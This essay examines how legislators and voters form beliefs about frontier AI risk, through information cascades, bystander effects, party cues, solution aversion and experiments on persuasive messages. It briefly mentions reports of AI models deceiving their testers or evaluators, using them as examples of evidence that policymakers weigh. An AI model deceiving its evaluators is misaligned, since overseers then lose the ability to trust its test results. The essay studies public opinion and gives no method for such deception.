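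Unlike a cascade, fear of ridicule tends to grow as more people conform. Bikhchandani and colleagues draw this contrast between cascades and conformity that people enforce with penalties. A fairly modest new disclosure could quickly change many minds in a legislature that is calm because of a cascade. But if members are already worried and afraid to say so, protecting them from ridicule would help more than another report.

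### Do people really reason like this?

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in a laboratory experiment published in 1997. They filled one urn with two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and another with one *a* and two *b*s. They picked an urn at random, and each participant privately drew a ball and put it back. The participants then guessed in turn which urn it was, each hearing the earlier guesses, and the experimenters paid those who were right. A single ball pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time. In 56 rounds, the earlier guesses became stronger evidence than any one draw, and cascades formed in 41 of those rounds. In some cascades, people followed the earlier guesses to the wrong urn even though their own ball pointed to the right one.

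Later experiments gave the theory less support. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether people weigh evidence as the model assumes and found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their choices much better than the model did. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, repeated and extended the research with 227 people and concluded that fewer than one in ten could make the necessary deductions.

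If people trust their own evidence more than they should, other people's calm will mislead them less often than the model predicts. But participants who drew balls from an urn knew how reliable their evidence was, while a legislator who has read a report about an AI system deceiving its testers may not know whether she has understood it or whether the test was any good. Deutsch and Gerard found that people were more open to informational influence when they were less sure of their own judgment, so legislators may give more weight to their colleagues than the participants gave to each other.

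### What a colleague's silence shows

In the model, every legislator makes a choice that the others can see. Real legislators mostly say nothing about AI, and their silence could mean they have looked into the danger and dismissed it, are worried and afraid to say so, or have never thought about it. How much a legislator should learn from her colleagues' silence depends on how likely they would be to speak if the danger were real.

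Imagine a senator who has read an alarming report and puts the chance that the danger is real at 50 percent. Five of her colleagues have read it too, and none has said anything. Suppose each would speak with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not. The chance that a given colleague stays silent is then 0.4 if the danger is real and 0.9 if it isn't. For five colleagues, assuming that they formed their judgments independently, the odds of danger become

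(0.4 ÷ 0.9)⁵ ≈ 0.017 to 1,

which means that her estimate should fall from 50 percent to about 2 percent. She would be right to discount the report heavily. If people who would normally shout about a fire are sitting quietly, there probably isn't one.

Now suppose that speaking is costly, because senators think that extreme predictions would damage their credibility. Each colleague would speak with probability only 0.15 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not. Silence is now likely either way, and the odds become

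(0.85 ÷ 0.95)⁵ ≈ 0.57 to 1.

Her estimate should fall only to about 36 percent. If she doesn't realize that her colleagues are afraid to speak, she may use the first set of figures and end up at 2 percent. She could make this mistake even if she fully understood the technical report.

A single speech can matter a lot in the second case. If only one of the five colleagues had spoken, the senator's estimate should be about 66 percent. In the first case, where people speak freely, it should be only 19 percent, since she would have expected about three to speak if the danger were real.

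The assumption of independence also makes a big difference. The five colleagues may all have asked the same adviser, who told them that the report was overblown. Their silence would then be evidence of only one judgment, so the senator should count it once. In the first case, that would leave her at 31 percent rather than 2 percent. Members of a party often rely on the same few specialists, so their colleagues' silence may be much weaker evidence than it appears.

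Even if the senator is right to lower her estimate of the risk from AI, that doesn't by itself justify doing nothing, though it does affect how much she should do. A student who thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a building is on fire can still get up and tell someone, because a false alarm does far less harm than burning to death.

### Evidence from other emergencies

Psychologists have repeated the bystander experiments many times since 1968, and the average effect is much smaller than in the smoke-filled room, where the share of Latané and Darley's students who reported the smoke fell from 75 percent to 10 percent. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people. On average, having others present reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. Roughly, this means that if 50 percent of people would help when alone, about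 36 percent would help in company.

The effect was also weaker in emergencies that people saw as dangerous. The British Psychological Society describes an earlier experiment by Peter Fischer, the lead researcher, in which participants watched a man become aggressive toward a woman. Some watched alone, and others sat with a stooge who shrugged and said they didn't want to get involved. When the man was small and thin, 50 percent of those alone went to help, compared with 6 percent of those with the stooge. When he was large and powerful, the figures were 44 and 40 percent. If danger weakens the effect, people should be especially unlikely to ignore a threat to all of humanity.

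Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognize dangerous emergencies, such as a large man attacking someone, faster and more clearly than less dangerous ones. Evidence about AI is rarely so clear. A model that deceives its testers might be dangerous, or it might be responding to an artificial test unlike anything in real life. The consequences could be enormous, but people have to recognize a danger before it can change how they behave. The objection still implies that calm colleagues should matter less as the evidence gets clearer, which makes the fire alarm argument less bleak than Yudkowsky supposed.

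The effect also depends on who the other bystanders are. Fischer and colleagues found that it was weaker when the others were real participants rather than actors told to do nothing, and when they weren't strangers. Legislators know each other and aren't under instructions to do nothing, so the effect may be weaker among them. They can also ask a colleague what she thought of a report, though the students in the smoky room could have asked each other too, and mostly didn't.

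Recordings of real violence look even more encouraging. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites research on security-camera footage from the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom, in which somebody intervened in nine out of ten incidents. But this high rate is weak evidence of how bystanders affect one another, because somebody in a group may well intervene even when each person is unlikely to. If ten people are watching and each has an independent 20 percent chance of stepping in, somebody will do so 89 percent of the time.

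Another difficulty is that most of these studies measured whether people helped. People might fail to help because they think nothing is wrong, expect somebody else to help, or are too upset to move. Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) favor a version of the last explanation, in which the presence of others increases a bystander's distress and leads to freezing or avoidance. If they are right, a passive bystander may fully believe there is an emergency. The research would then better explain why legislators don't act on AI risk than why they don't believe in it.

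### Is AI risk like smoke?

The students in the smoky room could see and smell the smoke themselves, but most legislators know about frontier AI risk only from what other people tell them. With less evidence of their own, they could depend more on how others react. But they can also see reactions from beyond the people around them. Nobody in the smoky room shouted that the building was on fire, whereas Nobel Prize winners and heads of AI companies have publicly warned of extinction. A legislator has to decide whether to follow the people giving these warnings or the colleagues who ignore them.

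She also has far more time than the students, who had six minutes. A legislator can spend months reading, asking questions and watching whether earlier warnings turn out to be right. Confusion is a less convincing explanation for several years of calm than for six minutes of it. But the extra time helps only if legislators use it to investigate, and most have other things to do. In an information cascade, they also have no reason to investigate further if other people's choices already seem to settle the matter.

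People may also be calm because they know something others don't. In the smoke-filled room, the two stooges knew there was no fire, so the students who copied them ended up with the right belief. A legislator whose calm colleague has spent years studying AI has good reason to take that calm seriously. She should learn much less from a colleague who hasn't read anything about AI, or who is calm only because everyone else is. Both colleagues can seem equally calm, so she needs to ask them what they have read and what would change their minds.

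### An experiment that would settle it

No published experiment appears to have varied how other people react to evidence about AI risk. Researchers have mostly varied the message instead. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the worst theme for mobilizing them, while risks to jobs and children were the best. Neuroscience News describes three online experiments in which political scientists at the University of Zurich showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain different headlines about AI, some presenting it as a catastrophic risk and others covering present harms such as discrimination. Neither project tested whether people respond differently to a message when those around them stay calm.

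A direct test could borrow Kinateder and Warren's three conditions. Researchers would privately ask voters how likely they think AI is to cause a catastrophe this century, then show everyone the same short film about a real test in which a model deceived its evaluators. They would randomly assign each voter to watch it alone, with two companions who seemed bored, or with two who seemed alarmed. The experiment would work best in person, because Kinateder and Warren found that a passive companion had less effect in virtual reality than in a real room.

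Afterwards, half the participants would answer in private and half aloud in front of their companions. The researchers would ask separately about possibility, probability, worry, regulation and voting. If bored companions lowered the estimates people gave in private, that would suggest informational influence, whereas a drop only in the estimates given aloud would suggest normative influence. If all three groups gave similar answers, the companions probably had little effect, and the view that people respond to the evidence itself would be more plausible. A private follow-up a month later would show whether any change had lasted.

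The researchers should also vary what participants are told about the bored companions. They could tell half the participants that their companions had worked on AI testing for years, and the other half that their companions had never studied it. Sensible participants would lower their estimates more when their companions were experts. If participants lowered them just as much in both groups, they would be treating the calm of uninformed people as evidence.

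Such a study would need to be fairly large. Suppose people's estimates typically differ from the average by about 30 percentage points. The researchers would then need about 565 people in each of two conditions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between them, or about 140 in each to detect a 10-point difference.

There are too few legislators for this experiment, and they are unlikely to agree to sit with actors. Their staff could take part in a simpler version. An organization that already gives AI briefings could randomly assign staffers to hear the same briefing either alone or in groups of three, and ask each for a private estimate of the risk before and after. If calm spreads as it seemed to in the smoke-filled room, the staffers briefed in groups should end up less worried than those briefed alone.

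## The view that party loyalty and dislike of regulation decide what people believe

On this view, voters and legislators judge a warning about AI mostly by who gives it and what they would have to accept if it were true. The person giving the warning has political allies and opponents, and the warning usually comes with a proposal. The smoke in Latané and Darley's experiment was different, because no political party had a position on it and a student could believe there was a fire without having to support a new law. If this view is right, the number of worried colleagues would matter less than which party they belong to.

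### How leaders' positions reach voters

The political scientist John Zaller gave an influential account of this process in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people know little about most issues and have no settled opinion on them. They pick up arguments from politicians and the news, reject those they recognize as coming from the side they oppose, and answer survey questions with whatever comes to mind first. Only people who follow politics fairly closely hear many of these arguments or can tell which side they come from.

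Zaller's account implies that the people who follow politics most closely tend to agree when the leaders of both parties agree, and move furthest apart when those leaders disagree.

Suppose, as an invented example, that half the voters in each party are worried about superintelligence. Democratic leaders then call it urgent, and Republican leaders call it a fantasy. Half of the voters who hear their own party's leaders adopt the leaders' position, and everyone else keeps their existing view. If 80 percent of attentive voters hear the leaders, 40 percent adopt their position and the other 60 percent remain evenly divided, so 70 percent of attentive Democrats and 30 percent of attentive Republicans are now worried. If only 10 percent of inattentive voters hear the leaders, 52.5 percent of inattentive Democrats and 47.5 percent of inattentive Republicans are worried. Without anyone having learned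 anything about AI, the gap between the parties is now 40 points among attentive voters and 5 points among inattentive ones.

*Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* describes earlier research that found the same pattern. When party leaders openly disagree, Republicans and Democrats with college degrees tend to differ more than those with less education, partly because the graduates are better at recognizing cues and defending their side. Legislators follow politics more closely than almost anyone, so if Zaller is right, they should divide over AI before their voters do.

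### Party over policy

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen tested how far a party's position can override a policy's content. He recruited students with strong liberal or conservative views and told them the study was about memory. They read a made-up news report about a state welfare program. One version was more generous than any real program, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance and college tuition. The other was harsher than any real program, with $250 a month for at most 18 months. The report also said either that 95 percent of House Democrats and 10 percent of House Republicans supported the program, or the reverse.

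The students then rated the program from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor). These are the averages for the 72 students whose answers Cohen used:

| Program | Party in favor | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh | Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous | Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh | Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 |

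Conservatives supported the generous welfare program most when Republicans backed it, and liberals supported the harsh one most when Democrats did. In a second experiment, liberal students who weren't told the parties' positions could tell the programs apart and preferred the generous one, by 4.75 to 3.31. When liberal students were told that Democrats backed the harsh program and Republicans the generous one, they preferred the harsh one, by 5.00 to 3.20. Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare were just as easily swayed.

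In a third experiment, conservative students who saw the parties' positions reported reading just as closely as those who didn't, and remembered about as many details, so they weren't being lazy. A fourth suggested that a party's support changed what students assumed about the facts of the policy, as well as the moral values they associated with it. This matters for AI because if a party's position changes what people believe the facts are, it might change their estimate of the danger as well as their opinion of a licensing law.

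The students were also unaware of the effect. In the first experiment, they rated their own philosophy of government (5.88 out of 7) and the details of the program (5.71) as the main reasons for their opinion, far above party views (3.25). A legislator who sincerely attributes her opinion of AI to the evidence could therefore be mistaken, and so could the peers who cited MI5 and Nobel laureates in the House of Lords.

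These were small groups of committed partisans, though, and the news reports quoted politicians giving reasons for their positions. When Cohen removed the quotations in a follow-up with 29 liberal students, support for the generous program still fell from 5.20 to 4.07 if the students learned that Democrats opposed it. So the party's position mattered even without the politicians' reasons, at least to students who cared a lot about politics.

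Researchers could test party loyalty among a wider public because Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on subjects such as guns, climate change and the minimum wage. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, told some people about a liberal statement by Trump, some about a conservative one and some about neither, then asked for their own views. The sample was 1,300 Americans, according to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?* Many moved toward whichever position they heard. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who called themselves conservative were among the most likely to follow him, even when he endorsed a liberal policy.

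People who knew little about politics were also especially likely to follow Trump, which seems to contradict Zaller. But Barber and Pope stated Trump's position in the question, so respondents didn't need to follow politics to learn it. Outside a survey, people who know little about politics may be the easiest to sway but the least likely to find out what their leaders think.

A follow-up, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, found that when Trump took a position unusual for their party, people were less willing to follow him on issues that mattered to them personally. When his position matched the party's traditional one, caring about the issue made them more willing to follow him. Since few voters rank AI among their top issues, a leader who took an unexpected position on it might meet little resistance.

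The effect may be much smaller for an unfamiliar technology, however. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports an experiment on proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Hearing about the idea from someone in their own party, rather than the other one, raised Republicans' trust in the messenger by 1.03 points on a scale from 0 to 10 and Democrats' by 1.26. It raised their support for the technology by only 0.37 and 0.41 points. That is about 4 percent of the scale, whereas changing which party was in favor moved Cohen's students by about 39 to 47 percent of the scale they used. Cohen's students learned that nearly a whole party was on one side. A voter who hears one senator warn about superintelligence is more like the geoengineering participants, who heard from a single messenger.

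### Doubting the problem because of the remedy

Some people might reject a warning about AI, even from their own party's leader, because they dislike the remedy the leader proposes. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this kind of reaction solution aversion.

In a climate change experiment published in 2014, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some read about a remedy that relied on government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, and others about one that relied on the free market, such as new green technology. When the remedy was regulation, 22 percent of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted, compared with 55 percent when the remedy relied on the market. Democrats believed the statement to about the same extent either way.

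Conservatives aren't the only people who do this. In another of Campbell and Kay's experiments, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how common violent home break-ins were when the proposed solution was to loosen gun laws.

The climate result has other possible explanations. Some Republicans may have taken the carbon tax as a sign that the forecast came from environmental campaigners, and trusted it less for that reason. That could be sensible if the campaigners would want the tax regardless of how much the planet warmed. Others may have rejected the forecast to express opposition to the tax, in which case their private estimate of the warming may not have changed.

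If solution aversion applies to AI, the remedies that campaigners propose could affect how many people believe their warnings. Someone who distrusts government will find it hard to accept the regulation and ban that ControlAI wants. The same person might take the danger more seriously if campaigners proposed making companies pay for the harm they cause, or funding security research. But a campaigner who warns of extinction and asks only for research money may make the danger seem less serious, and Campbell and Kay's experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

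People can dislike a remedy without denying the problem. Ruth Keller, the invented representative, opposes licensing but still puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent. To test whether solution aversion affects her estimate, someone would have to propose a remedy she liked and then ask her again. If her estimate rose to 5 percent without any new evidence about AI, her dislike of licensing had probably been lowering it.

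### Fitting risks to values

People can also divide over a danger when no leader has spoken about it and nobody has proposed a law. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues attribute this to cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's group. One person's opinion of nuclear power has almost no effect on whether anyone builds a reactor, but that person can lose friends for holding the wrong opinion. People therefore have more to gain from agreeing with their group than from being right.

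Kahan and his colleagues sort people by whether they prefer hierarchy or equality, and by whether they think individuals or the community should be responsible for people's welfare. People who favor hierarchy and individual responsibility tend to doubt environmental dangers, because taking them seriously would invite limits on business, while people who favor equality and community responsibility are often already suspicious of business and tend to believe in them.

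In an experiment published in 2009, researchers asked more than 1,800 Americans about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Most of them had heard little or nothing about it. Some read a balanced description of its possible benefits and risks, and the rest read nothing about either. Among those who read nothing, people with different values had similar opinions about whether the benefits outweighed the risks. Among those who read the description, opinions split by values. People who favored hierarchy and individual responsibility became more positive, and people who favored equality and community became more negative.

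This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that explaining AI risk will produce a consensus. It is harder to predict who would end up on which side. People who distrust large companies may readily believe that AI companies are endangering everyone, but people who value order and national strength may be just as alarmed by a machine that ignores the authorities. Nanotechnology also never became a major partisan issue in the United States. Most people never read a careful description of it, and politicians had little reason to fight over it.

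### What state legislators thought before ChatGPT

The experiments so far tested students or the general public. The fullest evidence on legislators comes from *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026). In December 2021, the researchers emailed a survey about AI to 7,355 American state legislators. By early 2022, legislators or staff members from 129 offices in 44 states had taken part.

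Sixty-five percent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Ninety-six percent agreed that AI should be carefully managed. On more specific questions, the parties agreed about some things and not others:

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Governments need to regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
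| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in online recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

Most Republicans who didn't want formal regulation preferred governments to monitor AI and offer incentives, and only 8 percent wanted companies to regulate themselves. Republicans were also about 31 points less supportive of building the government's expertise in AI.

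Republicans were nearly as likely as Democrats to call AI's risks a major concern, whereas solution aversion would predict that they play down the danger because they dislike the remedy. Perhaps a general question about risk didn't make them think of any particular law. The answers on police and weapons fit cultural cognition better, since the parties disagreed about the risks of AI where they already disagreed about the institution using it.

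The response rate was just under 2 percent, and legislators who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than most. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample but 54 percent of all state legislators. Because the sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the 29-point gap on formal regulation could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 points. The apparent agreement on other questions is less certain. The survey had an 80 percent chance of detecting a party gap only if it was about 25 points or more, so it could easily have missed a real 10-point difference over whether to regulate now.

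The survey was also done before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and it had no questions about extinction or loss of control. Its examples of AI included spam filters and systems that diagnose skin cancer. A legislator who called AI's risks a major concern was probably thinking of bias or privacy, so the answers are weak evidence of views on frontier AI risk. They are more useful as a record of what legislators thought about AI before their parties had firm positions on it.

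### What set off party conflict in Idaho and Colorado

Jacobson and colleagues also studied how AI bills fared in three states. They identify four things that can trigger party conflict over a new issue: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which established policy area the issue becomes attached to.

In 2019, Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature debated a bill on software that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. Opponents denied this, and the bill narrowly passed committee. Its Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, then emphasized transparency, arguing that nobody could see how much weight the software gave each factor. He dropped the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously.

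The bill had also gained an unusual ally in the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail and lose business when courts release people without it. The coalition's director helped draft the bill and testified for it. In the survey, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as a group to listen to on AI policy, and in Idaho an established industry was asking for regulation. Some legislators who had opposed the bill also became interested when a civil liberties lawyer described algorithms going wrong in the state's Medicaid program, because the example made the issue look like one of government power rather than criminal justice.

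Colorado's legislature handled two AI bills very differently. A 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote, with Republicans opposed. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce were among those that opposed it or wanted major changes, while 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified.

A year later, some of the Republicans who had spoken against that bill voted to restrict facial recognition. The new bill was stricter in some ways, because it temporarily stopped police and public schools from buying the technology. All six academics who testified supported it, and an association of police chiefs also wanted a pause. Only two witnesses testified against the bill, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little lobbying experience.

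Jacobson and colleagues call the tactic behind such successes subsystem shopping. Advocates attach a new issue to the policy area where the politics are most favorable. In Colorado, combining schools with policing helped keep the bill out of the usual argument about crime.

The researchers' cases show how quickly party alignment can change, but not which trigger mattered most. Idaho's bill became weaker at the same time as its supporters redefined the problem. Colorado's two bills differed in their subject, their witnesses and what they required. The researchers also chose only bills that became law, so they couldn't observe party conflict that stopped a bill. Legislators who changed their vote may not have changed their beliefs.

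Frontier AI risk has some of the features that kept Idaho's bill out of party conflict. Loss of control is a new problem that neither party has traditionally treated as its own issue, and many academics are willing to testify about it. But the remedies include licensing and bans, which are the sort of formal regulation that divided the legislators in the survey. AI companies also now lobby far more effectively than Clearview did.

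### Party and AI since ChatGPT

Jacobson and colleagues think the opportunity for cooperation has been closing since 2022, though it hadn't closed completely. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill. According to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 17 Republican governors had opposed the moratorium. If dislike of regulation decided everything, far more Republican senators should have voted to keep it, although some may have been defending states' power rather than AI rules. Michigan Public's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (2026) reported that legislators from both parties were still seeking to regulate AI in most states in early 2026.

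*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT became widely known. Republican officials were less supportive of regulating AI than Democrats were in both years. But support grew overall, and by 2023 a majority of the Republicans also favored government regulation. Something apparently outweighed any general dislike of regulation they had.

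Among voters, the size of the party gap depends heavily on the question. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Democrats and Republicans had moved far apart in their views of AI companies since 2024, but ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reported almost no party gap over whether the government has done too little about AI.

*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the German Greens and the US Democrats were more likely than other parties' supporters to favor moderating AI systems, for example to make them safer or less biased. Their views matched what their leaders were saying, but such gaps between parties can't show that voters are following their leaders. The leaders might be following the voters, or the match might be another case of homophily.

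No published experiment appears to have randomly varied what people hear about a party leader's position on frontier AI risk. The Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* describes a 2026 poll that came fairly close. It asked American voters whether they agreed with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV, the Republican senator Josh Hawley, the investor Marc Andreessen and others. Sixty percent agreed with the pope that builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 44 percent agreed with Hawley that AI works against the working man. Andreessen's statement got the least agreement. But each speaker had made a different claim, and moral discernment is easier to agree with than the idea that AI undermines America. The pollsters could have measured how much the speaker's party mattered by attributing Hawley's words to Hawley for a random half of the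 voters and to a Democrat for the rest.

### Can an argument get past a party leader?

At its most extreme, this view implies that evidence about AI cannot persuade people whose leader has dismissed the danger. The best evidence against that is an experiment by Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand, published in 2023. Rand and Tappin describe it in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy). In September 2021, the researchers surveyed more than 5,000 people who had voted for Trump or Biden and supported that candidate's party. Each person gave an opinion on 5 of 24 issues, such as tariffs, the death penalty and foreign aid. Before answering, people saw their leader's position, an argument against that position, both or neither.

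The crucial comparison is between people who saw only the leader's position and people who saw both that position and an argument. Suppose 40 percent of Republicans would support an AI licensing law if they had read nothing about it. Reading only an argument for the law raises support to 46 percent, and learning only that Trump opposes it lowers support to 34 percent. If loyalty stops people from taking in the argument, support among those who see both should be near 34 percent. If they treat the argument and Trump's opposition as separate pieces of evidence, support should be around 40 percent.

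Tappin and his colleagues found that leaders' positions influenced their supporters, but that arguments were about as persuasive whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed. MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) quotes the researchers calling their results "clear and unequivocal." Brailey and Kelly (2024) reanalyzed the study in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and found that the results held up.

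Party cues can still do harm. In the licensing example, Trump's opposition cancels out the argument's whole benefit. The experiment also made sure that people read the argument, whereas voters at home can ignore it. And it gave people only their leader's position, without the supporting arguments that friendly news programs would normally provide. Some people may already have known their leader's position on familiar issues such as the death penalty, so being told it may have made less difference than it would on a new issue such as AI.

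Research on COVID-19 bears more closely on whether people believe in a danger. *Endorsements vs. information* found that an endorsement by Trump in October 2020 increased support for the vaccine among Republicans and reduced it among Democrats. Information about how well the vaccines worked, given without a politician's endorsement, increased willingness to get vaccinated by similar amounts among strong Democrats and strong Republicans.

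*How Bad is it?*, an experiment from June 2020, tested whether Trump's rhetoric changed how serious Republicans thought the pandemic was, and found no direct evidence that it did. The experiment may have come too late to detect an effect, because Republicans had already become much less concerned since April. Information critical of the administration's response backfired and reduced concern about the virus, a kind of resistance that Tappin and his colleagues didn't find. By June, admitting that the virus was serious may have felt like criticizing the president. So far, few voters have a comparable reason to defend a leader's record on superintelligence.

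Party cues also seem to influence people less when they know more about a policy. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* describes two large experiments in which giving Americans facts about a policy made them rely less on their party's position, while encouraging them to think harder did not. If people follow their party partly because they lack other information, explaining AI risk to them should reduce the party's influence.

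Kahan's nanotechnology experiment seems to conflict with these findings, because information pushed people's views apart. One difference is that his participants read about benefits and risks together, so they could give more weight to whichever suited their values. The arguments in Tappin's experiment and the vaccine information each supported only one side. Voters who follow the AI debate hear that AI could cure diseases, that it could kill everyone and that slowing down would help China, so their situation is more like that of Kahan's participants.

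## The view that people respond to arguments and events, not to one another

Kahan's nanotechnology experiment suggests that hearing about AI's benefits and dangers together should divide people, but an experiment on AI found little sign of this. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy shortly before the American election of November 2024. They randomly picked some to read a statement by a made-up politician, who thought AI and automation might create or destroy jobs and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers. Demand for government action was 4 percentage points higher among these people than among those who read nothing. Those willing to sign a petition were also more likely to choose a balanced one over one strongly for or against the technology.

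The fourth explanation of how people form their views of frontier AI risk is that they respond directly to evidence from incidents in the news, statements by experts and their own use of AI, and do so in much the same way whatever group they belong to. On this view, two friends who become alarmed in the same month have probably read the same news rather than influenced each other.

### Groups that move together

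Coppock (2021) gives the general theory behind this view in *Persuasion in Parallel*. He argues from many randomized experiments that people from opposing groups who receive the same information change their opinions in the same direction and by about the same small amount.

Suppose 60 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans support licensing AI developers. On Coppock's theory, a good article in favor might raise those figures to 65 and 35 percent, and a good article against might lower them to 55 and 25. If people twisted evidence to suit what they already believed, the article against licensing would increase Democrats' support for it. Coppock thinks the well-known studies that reported this kind of backlash had weak designs, and that the result disappears in stronger ones.

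Some of these changes last. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Influencers* describes experiments in which reading a newspaper opinion piece raised agreement with its position from about 50 to 65 percent. Both Democrats and Republicans moved, and most of the effect remained 30 days later.

Coppock treats cues from a group as separate from information, and suspects that they help explain why Democrats and Republicans start with such different views. His theory is about how people change their minds, so party loyalty could still explain much of what they believed beforehand.

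In Coppock's *Conversation among critics*, the political scientist Diana Mutz asks whether groups that move in parallel can ever agree. In the licensing example they can't, because the gap is 30 points whichever article people read. This may matter less for AI, since the parties began closer together on many questions. Battiston and colleagues' results are more encouraging than Coppock's theory, because people moved most when a statement contradicted what they already thought. For example, an optimistic statement reduced demand for government action only among people who had been pessimistic. This makes sense if people learn less from an argument they have already heard.

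### Testing messages about AI

Among people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. A purely pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences by country or political ideology, which is close to what the fourth explanation predicts. But the statements were about jobs, not catastrophe, and they were attributed to a fictitious politician, so readers had no real leader to follow. Readers also had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, whereas voters outside the study can stop reading.

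When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people about two months later, they found no remaining effect on policy preferences, but the second survey was too small to rule one out. Assuming people from each group returned at the same rate, the smallest effect of the pessimistic statement that the survey had an 80 percent chance of detecting was about 7 points, so it could easily have missed an effect of 3 points.

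A media-framing experiment run in May 2024 and published the next year used longer messages. About 3,000 Americans read a mock news article of some 400 words on AI's benefits, a similar one on its risks, or a one-sentence definition of AI. They then rated AI's likely effect on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). The article on risks lowered the average rating by 0.80 points, nearly four times as much as it raised support for federal regulation (0.21 points). The article on benefits raised the average rating by 0.40 points and had no clear effect on support for regulation.

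*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three University of Zurich experiments that tested warnings of catastrophe. They ran in 2024, two with 3,000 people each and one with 4,800. Participants saw five headlines, each with a short text, about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. In the first experiment, the catastrophic headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and in the third by 0.25. These are changes of 6 or 7 percent of the scale. When the scale ran from 1 to 10, the increase was 0.31 points, which could be due to chance given the number of outcomes tested.

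Respondents rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the problem, so someone who gave a higher rating might have thought that a catastrophe had become more probable, or only that one was possible.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether warnings about extinction distract people from present harms such as bias and misinformation, as some critics fear. In the second experiment, people who saw the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale, as the critics would expect. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Participants considered present harms more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they saw. People can apparently take in a new danger without forgetting the others, although a few headlines in a survey are a weak test of the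 effects of years of news coverage.

People can believe a warning without acting on it, and in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* existential risk motivated people less than jobs or children. The researchers wrote 18 messages on six themes. Participants saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, 15 times in all. Weapons of mass destruction, which are part of frontier AI risk, did moderately well. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, so people of different ages and politics mostly agreed on what they found least compelling.

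Messages about tangible harm also did better than messages that appealed to consensus or to what other people were doing. This suggests that people care more about the danger than about each other, but the evidence is limited because participants were reporting which messages they thought would move them, and people are poor judges of that. For example, students in Cohen's study were sure they had judged a welfare program on its details when they had mostly followed their party.

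### An evening at Harvard

The most direct evidence that arguments can change the probability people assign to extinction comes from a public event at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about why advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

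*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports audience members' anonymous estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent after it.

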